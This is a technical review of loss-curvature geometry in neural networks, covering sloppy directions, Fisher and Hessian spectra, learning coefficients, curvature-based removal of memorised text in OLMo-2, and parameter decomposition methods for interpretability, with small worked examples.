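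If the task so far requires only that a₁b₁ be 1.2, then a₂b₂ can also change freely. This changes the network's predictions but not its performance on the task. Ersoy and colleagues call this a contingent symmetry because it lasts only until the task includes the second feature. They prove that, at an exact fit, each independent requirement added to the task turns one flat direction into a curved one and raises the rank of the Fisher matrix by one.

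A third kind of flatness is weak sensitivity, the usual kind in a sloppy model. Suppose the task includes both features, but x₂ typically varies by only 0.01 while x₁ varies by 1. The curvature for changes in a₂b₂ is then 10,000 times smaller than it would be if x₂ varied as much as x₁. More precise measurements, or inputs with larger values of x₂, could still determine the product a₂b₂, but no measurements of the network's output could separate a₂ from b₂.

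The next table gives the curvature in each direction when both inputs vary equally and the two weights in each pair are equal. In the last two columns, the training loss also includes a weight penalty, a common term that discourages large weights. The penalty is (β/2) times the sum of the squared weights, with β = 0.5.

| Change | Task with feature 1 only | Task with both features | Both features and a penalty | Fisher information with the penalty |
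|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a₁b₁ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Raise a₂b₂ | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise a₁, lower b₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Raise a₂, lower b₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The penalty gives the architectural directions a curvature of 2β, or 1.0, although moving along them still has no first-order effect on the predictions. Ersoy and colleagues warn against treating this curvature as information about the task. Ranking the directions in the table by training-loss curvature would place both uninformative directions above the one that carries the second feature.

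Subtracting the penalty's own curvature would remove only half of the 1.0. The other half comes from the error that remains because the penalty keeps the products below their targets. The Fisher matrix includes neither contribution, so it is better than the Hessian for finding stiff directions in a network trained with a weight penalty.

Ersoy and colleagues prove their results about whole networks only when the network is linear. They have not tracked the Hessian or Fisher spectrum of a nonlinear network through training, but they describe doing so as a natural next experiment.

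A linear network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 outputs has 5,500 weights, leaving aside constant terms. By the formula in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026), symmetries make 4,500 directions exactly flat, with zero Hessian eigenvalues. The other 1,000 are not flat. In their account, nonlinear functions between the layers break many of these symmetries, but only weakly, so many of the zero eigenvalues become small positive ones.

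A direction with a tiny eigenvalue may be nearly flat because the data hardly test it, or because the network is close to having a symmetry. We can't tell which from the eigenvalue alone.

### When a direction is exactly flat

The ellipsoid of near-equal fits, whose half-widths are 1/√λ, is misleading when a direction is exactly flat. An eigenvalue of zero gives an infinite width, which implies that the weights could move in a straight line forever without worsening the fit. But in the four-weight model without a penalty, a straight step of length δ that raises a₁ and lowers b₁ increases the loss by δ⁴/8. The weights can move without changing the loss only along the curve a₁b₁ = 1.2, which an ellipsoid can't represent.

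If the target for a product ab is zero, the best fits lie on two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The quadratic approximation fails there. Every second derivative of the loss is zero, so the approximation is flat in all directions, but raising a and b together increases the loss. Similar points occur in networks when an unused hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

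*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) explains that many different settings of a neural network's weights give the same function or the same loss, so the details of one setting may be arbitrary. Statisticians call such models singular. For example, many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output, so the size of a single weight may mean little.

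Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies the whole set of weights that perform almost equally well. Let V(t) be the volume of weights near the trained network whose loss is within t of the trained network's loss. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly V(t) shrinks as t approaches zero. If the coefficient is 2, for example, halving t divides the volume by 2², or 4.

| Loss near the minimum | How the volume shrinks | Local learning coefficient |
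|---|---|---|
| ½a² + ½b² | As t | 1 |
| ½a² + 0.0000005b² | As t | 1 |
| ½a² + b⁴ | As t^¾ | ¾ |
| ½a² | As t^½ | ½ |

An ordinary curved direction adds ½ to the coefficient, however small its curvature, and an exactly flat one adds nothing. In the second row, b has one millionth the curvature of a but adds just as much. The exact coefficient therefore distinguishes flat directions from curved ones, but not sloppy directions from stiff ones.

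In practice, researchers can't compute volumes in millions of dimensions. They let the weights wander at random near their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average. For a loss that is quadratic, the standard estimator gives a direction with eigenvalue λ a contribution of

½ × nβλ / (nβλ + γ)

Here n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the loss restrains the weights (it isn't the penalty above), and γ sets the strength of a separate pull toward their starting point. A direction with λ a hundred times larger than γ/(nβ) contributes 0.495, and one with λ a hundred times smaller contributes 0.005. The estimate is roughly half the number of directions with λ above γ/(nβ), a cutoff that depends on the chosen settings. If the eigenvalues are evenly spread, the estimate depends on those settings too, like any count of stiff directions in a sloppy model.

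*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to a small language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has two layers of attention heads, which bring forward selected information from earlier tokens. The researchers varied the weights of one head at a time and kept the rest fixed.

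Heads that follow simple rules had low coefficients. An example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Heads that memorised common token sequences had higher coefficients, and in the second layer the coefficient tended to rise with the number of sequences memorised. When the researchers grouped heads automatically by how their coefficients changed during training, the groups matched the types identified from the heads' behaviour.

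When they repeated the measurement on computer code, two induction heads with nearly equal coefficients on ordinary training data had clearly different ones. Disabling the head with the higher coefficient on code mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

The estimator assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the coefficients more than their exact values. They also kept all the other weights fixed, so the coefficients don't account for heads compensating for one another, which could make some apparently important weights replaceable.

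### Networks that do not fit the pattern

Hayden, Alemi and colleagues (2018), in *Jeffrey's prior sampling of deep sigmoidal networks*, found no hyper-ribbon in networks that compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, although they had expected one. They fixed each trained network's weights, varied the activations in its most compressed layer, and measured the widths of the resulting set of images.

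In a network with ten such activations, trained only on the digit 1, each width was 1.17 times the next smaller one, so the largest was about four times the smallest. In two networks with 30 activations, trained on all the digits, the ratio was 1.03, and the largest width was about 2.4 times the smallest. Hayden and colleagues describe these shapes as slightly stretched balls and suggest that training led the networks to use their activations about equally.

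This is compatible with the evidence about weights. Hayden and colleagues note that an earlier study of the weights did find a ribbon-like manifold. Sloppiness in a network's weights need not carry over to its activations, so a researcher looking for stiff combinations has to decide which quantities to combine.

The sensitivity of a large language model is also partly concentrated in individual weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, estimated the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly the model's answers respond to one weight. The researchers then trained the model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, but allowed only the most sensitive weights to change. Training 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement from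 full training, and training 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why so many weights have little effect. The model gives every possible next token a score, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally hardly changes which one the model chooses. If the two are equally likely and no other token is plausible, that weight has a Fisher value of 0. If the weight raised only one of the scores, its Fisher value would be 0.25 times the square of the rate at which that score rises with the weight.

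However, the most sensitive weights are not necessarily the best determined. A diagonal entry measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed, so it leaves out the kind of compensation that made the PC12 model's rate constants so uncertain. Researchers would also need the off-diagonal entries to find out how far a language model's weights can compensate for one another.

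## What is lost when a language model's least sensitive weight directions are removed?

Zhang and colleagues found that training only a language model's most sensitive weights gave most of the benefit of training them all. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did the opposite experiment. They deleted the least sensitive combinations of weights, rather than single weights, to see what the model could no longer do. They used OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training text is public, so they could check which passages a model had memorised. The deletion removed most of the memorised text and left logical reasoning almost intact, but also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts.

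### Approximating the curvature of one weight matrix

A weight matrix turns a list of incoming activations, a, into a list of outputs. Let g be the list of gradients of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is then gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, equal to the product of their gradients averaged over many tokens. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 1.6 quadrillion entries, far too many to store.

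K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the average of a product with a product of two averages:

average of (gᵢaⱼ × gₖaₗ) ≈ (average of gᵢgₖ) × (average of aⱼaₗ)

This approximation would be exact if activations and gradients were independent. It leaves two much smaller matrices, G for the gradients and A for the activations, which together have 116 million entries here. Each eigenvector u of G combines with each eigenvector v of A to form an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix, whose eigenvalue is the product of the eigenvalues of u and v. Changing the weights in that direction changes how strongly the input pattern v produces the output pattern u.

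Merullo and colleagues computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text. To compute the gradients, they sampled each next token from the model's own predicted probabilities, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires. K-FAC treats every weight matrix separately, so it misses any case where a change in one layer offsets a change in another.

### Deleting the flat part

The edit has four steps:

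1. Rewrite the weight matrix W in the new basis as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the pair (uᵢ, vⱼ) in W.
2. Rank the pairs by eigenvalue.
3. Keep the top pairs until their eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total, which was 60% for the language model.
4. Set all the other entries of C to zero and convert back to ordinary weights.

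Suppose a matrix has two inputs that usually rise and fall together, and its rows, (3, 1) and (2, 0), hold the weights for its first and second outputs. Let A have eigenvalues of 4 for the sum of the inputs and 1 for their difference, and let G have eigenvalues of 2 for the first output and 1 for the second.

| Input pattern | Output | Eigenvalue of the pair | Running share of the total | Decision |
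|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | First | 4 × 2 = 8 | 53% | Keep |
| Sum | Second | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% | Keep |
| Difference | First | 1 × 2 = 2 | 93% | Delete |
| Difference | Second | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | Delete |

The edited rows are (2, 2) and (1, 1). For the common input (1, 1), the outputs are 4 and 2 before and after the edit. For the unusual input (1, −1), they change from 2 and 2 to 0 and 0. The edit has no effect on typical inputs, but it removes any ability that depended on the difference between an input's two components.

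An eigenvalue describes the effect of a small change, but setting an entry Cᵢⱼ to zero can be a large change. In the quadratic approximation, deleting a pair with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λCᵢⱼ². Because the ranking uses only λ, pruning may remove a flat direction along which the model has large weights.

### Recitation

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to layers 23 to 25 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter model. They changed two of the three weight matrices in each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. They then tested the model on web passages and historical quotations it had memorised. Given 64 tokens of a web passage, the original model could produce the next 48 exactly. For the quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

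The edit was compared with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet takes a set of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. A singular-value cut removes the components that contribute least to the weight matrix itself, without using any data.

| | Original | Curvature edit | Singular-value cut | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
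| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20% after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet was much less effective on the quotations, which were not among the passages it was trained to remove.

Exact recitation is a strict test, because a model that gets each next token right 93% of the time will reproduce only about 3% of 48-token passages without a mistake. Some of the memorised text also remained. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position at which the prompt began, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory.

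The singular-value cut did about as well as the curvature edit. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value cut. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of the weights may line up with the most common activations, which would make the two cuts similar, but they did not test this directly. Their benchmark tables for other abilities include BalancedSubnet but not the singular-value cut, so it is unclear whether choosing directions by curvature is necessary to get the pattern of losses described below.

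The flat directions can be found without examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues needed such examples to choose which layers to edit and how strongly. They used half of their 1,000 web passages for this. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where they work, suggests that later versions might avoid this step and calls the method "not yet mature".

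The edit worked even better on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the photographs, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Editing two of its layers cut the share of these photographs given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without random labels. The singular-value cut removed just as much memorisation, but only 58.9% of the randomly labelled photographs then got their true label.

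### What happened to other abilities

The next table shows how much of its original accuracy the 7-billion-parameter model kept on the main benchmarks, with one example of each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | Trivia with the relevant article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
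| Questions from memory | 74–86% | PopQA, a test of factual recall | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Web passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |

The model did worse on some tasks outside these ranges. Its accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, about 40% of the original score.

Some errors were very specific. In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and set up the correct addition, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at 26%.

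Removing these directions reduced accuracy on rare facts much more than on common ones. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest cities of countries but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training text.

The activations give some evidence that these losses come from the deleted directions in particular. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the least flat tenth 26% more strongly. In the edited layers, the model relied on the flat directions more for arithmetic problems than for ordinary text. It relied on them less for questions that came with a relevant fact, which the edited model still answered well, than for memorised text.

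### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In an earlier paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured the curvature of the loss around each training image and found that it was higher for images the network had memorised more strongly. This curvature describes changes to the image rather than the weights, but Merullo and colleagues expect memorisation to involve high curvature in the weights too, because a small change to them can break an exact memory. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also reports that memorised sequences depend on pathways that are more sensitive to noise.

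A weight direction that supports one memorised example can have high curvature for that example but look flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 examples and memorised 100 of them. One direction in its weights supports a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for every example. Each memorised example also has its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that example and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, each of these private directions has a curvature of 0.05, one-twentieth that of the shared direction.

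Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling in the average, but contributions to the Fisher matrix can't be negative, so they can't cancel.

The same dilution affects any ability that few tokens require. If only one token in a thousand depends on addition, a direction that is essential for addition will look sloppy on average. Similarly, many rate constants in the PC12 model mattered for the full data but not for Erk activity alone. Merullo and colleagues chose which predictions count when they averaged over general text.

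It is less certain how far memories have private directions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed memorised sequences through the training of the Pythia models. For sequences that occurred at most five times in the training text, updates from other text had little effect on average, as we would expect if memories had private directions. For sequences that occurred more often, updates from other text kept pushing the weights away from the memorised solution, so the model seems to have needed the repetition to retain them. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers were the most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited fairly late ones. The two groups studied different models and measured different things, so this isn't a direct contradiction.

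Curvature can also be a poor measure of memorisation for individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, curvature shows when a model starts to memorise but not how often it copies a given image.

### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on networks small enough for them to calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so stiffest directions in the first layer, the network classified real images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two kinds of image in this way.

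The result also depended on which data Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix. In another network's training data, 10% of the real photographs had wrong labels. When they used only correctly labelled photographs to compute the matrix, they could separate general performance from memorised labels fairly well, even across the whole network. Once they included the mislabelled ones, they could separate the two only in some layers, not across the network as a whole. This limits the method, because someone who wants to remove memorised errors may not know which examples are clean.

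In one experiment, small transformers (the type of network used in language models) were trained to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. With long training, they memorised the rules in the training set and got worse at new ones. Removing the flat directions from one MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Removing them from any other part of the network only made performance worse.

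Another experiment suggests that memorised noise images share directions with one another, so not every memory has its own. Deleting the nine directions to which the network's output for one noise image was most sensitive reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on real test images fell by less than one percentage point. By contrast, deleting the directions of a mislabelled photograph had almost no effect on other mislabelled photographs.

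Bernstein and colleagues explain the loss of useful abilities with a linear model that they can solve. Each example has some useful features and some "barcode" features, which are random numbers unrelated to the correct label. In a limited sample, the barcodes happen to correlate with the errors in the labels, so the fit uses them to memorise those errors. If there are d barcode features, r useful features and n examples, deleting the barcodes after the fit lowers the error on new examples by

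d / (n − r − d − 1)

times the variance of the label noise. With d = 100 and n − r = 401, the improvement is a third of that variance.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which features are barcodes, so we have to choose which directions to remove by their eigenvalues. A useful feature can be distinguished from the barcodes only if its variance is more than 1 + √(d/(n − r)) times theirs, or about 1.5 times here. A weaker useful feature mixes with the barcodes, so removing the low-eigenvalue directions removes part of it along with the memorised noise. Rare facts and arithmetic in a language model could be weak features of this kind, although Bernstein and colleagues did not test that.

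### Would any damage do the same?

Arithmetic and rare facts may be so fragile that a model would lose them whichever directions were removed. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in seven ways, including random noise, random deletion of weights and standard compression methods. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Rare facts failed before common ones, and each extra number in a sum made arithmetic more fragile.

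Wang and Bagci model the fraction of its score that a task keeps after damage as exp(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. If damage leaves one task with 95% of its score, the same damage leaves a task four times as fragile with 81% and one eight times as fragile with 66%. I chose these fragilities to illustrate the formula, but differences like these could explain how the same level of damage produces a range like the one from logic to arithmetic in the edited model.

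Two other results from 2026 support this account. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of several models to four bits. Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. Most of the lost facts were rare, and random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20% and lowered accuracy on two tests of factual recall by 17% and 26%, close to what this pattern would predict. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing whole layers reduced average accuracy on simple arithmetic from 72.5% to 29%.

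The measured loss also depends on how the tests are scored. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, and nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed after correction for guessing or for the format of the answer. In one of the reasoning tests that Merullo and colleagues used, the model must say whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4% after the edit, so the model kept 88% of its score. But guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only 60% of its lead over guessing. This correction doesn't affect the true-or-false expressions, on which the edited model improved.

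Other evidence suggests that the choice of directions matters. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 90% of its accuracy on the school word problems, compared with 66% after the curvature edit, and 98% on trivia answered from memory, compared with 83%. But BalancedSubnet is trained to limit damage on ordinary text, so it isn't a substitute for random damage. The shared order that Wang and Bagci found did not extend to long answers. Pruning also made multi-step reasoning more fragile, whereas the curvature edit left most logical reasoning intact.

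General fragility probably explains much of the loss of rare facts and may explain part of the loss of arithmetic. A direct test would be to remove randomly chosen directions from the same three layers until perplexity rose by the same 20%, then compare the abilities that remained.

### Memorised sums or a precise calculator?

The loss of arithmetic doesn't show that the model had memorised the answers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions could instead contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism that few inputs use.

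Researchers have since found such a mechanism in another model. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by working out remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on, and together these remainders identify 14. The model uses the same neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. When the researchers changed the output of these neurons, the model's answers changed accordingly.

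This is a general method rather than a list of memorised answers. But most text contains little arithmetic, so changing the weights involved could still have little effect on the model's average loss. Nobody has reported the curvature of the loss for these weights, and OLMo-2 may add numbers differently.

### Writing into the flat directions

Other researchers change models along flat directions to try to preserve the models' general abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to restrict edits to these low-curvature directions. *CurvDelta* (2026) applies a similar restriction when training a model on mathematics and code, and when making it forget chosen material. It reports a better balance than earlier methods between making the intended change and retaining other abilities.

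These results are compatible with the damage that Merullo and colleagues observed. The guarantee in *CurvDelta* depends on the size of the change as well as the curvature, and a small step along a flat direction can be harmless even if removing the weights' entire component along that direction is not. But the curvature is computed from a particular sample of text, so the guarantee gives little protection to an ability that is rare in that sample.

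## Can a network's weights be split into combinations that each do one job?

Merullo and colleagues' ranking of weight combinations separated memorised passages from logical reasoning fairly well, but a single K-FAC direction doesn't necessarily correspond to a task a person would recognise. Other researchers have tried to divide a network into parts that each do one job and can be studied, removed or changed separately. The earliest of these attempts also relied on the curvature of the loss. Later ones looked for parts that the network uses for only a few inputs.

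### Hessian eigenvectors for two skills

In 2023, two researchers built an image classifier that could solve its task in two ways. Each training picture was the average of a handwritten digit and a black-and-white pattern with the same label, so the network could use either the digit or the pattern alone. The network learned both skills. It correctly classified about 95% of the mixed pictures and more than half of the pictures that showed only a digit or only a pattern.

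The researchers then tried to destroy one skill and keep the other, using a version of the network with extra training on each kind of picture. They computed the stiffest Hessian eigenvectors for digits alone and for patterns alone. To damage digit reading, they took a stiff eigenvector for digits, subtracted its components along the stiff eigenvectors for patterns, and moved the weights in the remaining direction. The loss rose for digits and stayed low for patterns.

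This method needs a separate data set for each skill, because the eigenvectors for mixed data don't separate the skills. Suppose a model has two weights and two skills, A and B, and half of the inputs need A while the other half need B. On inputs that need A, the output responds only to the component of a weight change along (1, 0), and on inputs that need B, only to the component along (0.6, 0.8). Averaging over all inputs gives a Fisher matrix with 0.68 and 0.32 on the diagonal and 0.24 in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2), and changing the weights along either eigenvector affects both skills equally.

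| Kind of input | Response along the stiff eigenvector (0.89, 0.45) | Response along the sloppy eigenvector (0.45, −0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs job A | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Needs job B | 0.89 | −0.45 |

Both kinds of input depend on each eigenvector to the same degree. The stiff eigenvector lies halfway between the two jobs, and the sloppy one represents the difference between them. If only 1% of inputs needed B, the stiff eigenvector would point almost exactly along A. The other eigenvector would have an eigenvalue of just 0.006, although the inputs that need B would still respond strongly along it.

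The two researchers also described a method that doesn't need separate data sets. They pushed the weights of a small arithmetic network along Hessian directions until one of several parallel circuits broke. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed to explain one behaviour.) They considered this method the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models.

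### Discarding the directions that do nothing

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) noted that many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so the setting that training reaches may obscure the computation. They proposed rewriting the network in a form without these flat directions, which they expected to be easier to interpret.

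To decide which changes matter, they used a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. It is zero at the trained weights even if training stopped early, and its Hessian there depends only on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. As with the gradients in K-FAC, the sensitivity to one weight is the activation that it multiplies times the effect of the sum to which it contributes. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues identify three ways for a direction to be flat:

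- **Activations that always vary together.** If two units always have equal activations, incoming weights of 3 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 2. If the next layer has 100 units, this one coincidence frees 100 directions.
- **Sums that affect the output only in certain combinations.** Changes outside those combinations have no first-order effect.
- **ReLU units that switch on for the same inputs.** These units act together as a linear block, so a change that mixes their incoming weights can be undone in their outgoing ones.

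They also measured the learning coefficient at a chosen level of loss instead of in the limit of zero loss. In one of their examples, a parameter w has a loss of c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, w counts as half a parameter when the tolerated loss is well above 0.0001, and as a whole parameter when it is well below. This effective parameter count can count a weakly curved direction as less than a whole parameter, which the exact coefficient can't do. The researcher has to choose the level of loss, just as counting stiff directions requires choosing a cutoff.

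Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the theory, presented a practical version alongside it, called the Local Interaction Basis, and tested it. The method gives each layer's activations new coordinates in two steps. The first step finds the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary and drops those without variation. The second uses gradients to align the remaining coordinates with their effects on the next layer, and drops any that have no effect on later computation. Ideally, each coordinate then interacts with only a few in the next layer.

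The method worked on two small networks, one trained on modular addition and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. In the addition network, the new coordinates fell into groups that matched the frequencies the network used for its sums, though the researchers call this example cherry-picked. The method failed on language models. It made interactions only slightly sparser than the first step alone did in a model with a million parameters, and no sparser in GPT-2 small. The researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either language model.

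One likely reason is superposition. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. For example, five features can share a plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. Any basis for the plane has only two directions, so at least three of the features will appear as mixtures of those two. Apollo Research had deliberately left superposition out of the theory, and suggested that methods which allow for it may find more interpretable features. Someone replying in the discussion of the work guessed that the method failed because language models use more feature directions than dimensions.

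### Directions that few inputs use

In the example with jobs A and B, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) describe the model better than the eigenvectors do, because each input needs only one of them. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) search for such directions in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*.

For each input, the method picks a second input at random and measures the difference between the network's two outputs. It then computes how a small change in each weight would alter that difference. These numbers, one per weight, form a gradient. From many such gradients, the method learns a set of directions that can approximately rebuild each gradient using only a few directions at a time. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and several can involve the same weights.

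Chrisman and colleagues tested this on toy networks that they had designed to contain separate computations:

| Task | Directions found | Error in the rebuilt gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 5 features through 2 hidden units | One per feature | 19% |
| Compute weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | One per input | 6.4% |
| Square each of 5 inputs | One per input | 32% |

The researchers attribute much of the 32% error to a setting that allowed fewer than one direction per input on average. In a fourth network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five, and the method found a direction for each group. When the researchers moved the weights along one direction, the outputs that depended on it changed much more than the others. This held even in the squaring network, where they had expected gradients to be less reliable over long distances.

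Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a small language model, trained on children's stories, into 100 directions. One direction mattered most where "you" follows "Thank", and another where "a" follows "Once upon". But the error was 40%, which left much of the block's behaviour unexplained. For a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but many of the directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used. They present both results as preliminary, with little tuning.

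These directions describe ways to change the network. They aren't parts of it, because they don't add up to the trained weights.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides the trained weights into parameter components, which are vectors in the space of the weights that sum to the whole network. The method has gone through three main versions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, state four requirements for the components:

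1. They sum to the network's weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
3. The others can be removed, completely or partly and in any combination, without changing the output for that input.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, a researcher could call the whole network one component and declare the work finished.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes its weaknesses. Each component was as large as the network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The method used gradients to estimate which components the network needed for each input, and gradients can be misleading. The researcher also had to choose in advance how many components to use for each input.

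Their stochastic version instead breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent has an input pattern and an output pattern, and it adds the output pattern to the matrix's output in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations match the input pattern. For the matrix of 40 million weights in the K-FAC example, each subcomponent needs only 14,000 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into full components.

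Small auxiliary networks predict each piece's importance for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards 0. A piece should therefore keep a high importance only if shrinking it would change the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In a network that represents five features in two dimensions, it recovered the right direction for each feature, with lengths within about 1% of the true ones. The method's first version had made them about 10% too short. When they inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the network, the method split that matrix into two pieces rather than five, which is correct because almost every input uses the whole matrix.

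Another network used 50 hidden units to compute 100 simple functions. The method found 100 pieces in the matrix leading into those units, one for each function. Each piece was spread over many units, so a researcher studying the units one at a time would have had difficulty seeing the separate functions.

A subcomponent is part of the trained weights, while a stiff eigenvector is a direction in which they could change. The method also chooses subcomponents so that each input needs only a few, instead of ranking directions by average sensitivity as the eigenvalues do. It can therefore pick out a piece that looks sloppy on average only because few tokens need it.

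### Removing pieces in the worst combination

The third requirement is the hardest to check. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tried only that would call both unimportant, even though removing either one alone shifts the output by 5.

Random removal would expose this pair but can miss worse cases. Suppose 50 pieces each add 1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 1. The total is zero whether all of them are present or all are removed. Multiplying each piece by its own random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the total by about 3, while keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one shifts it by 50.

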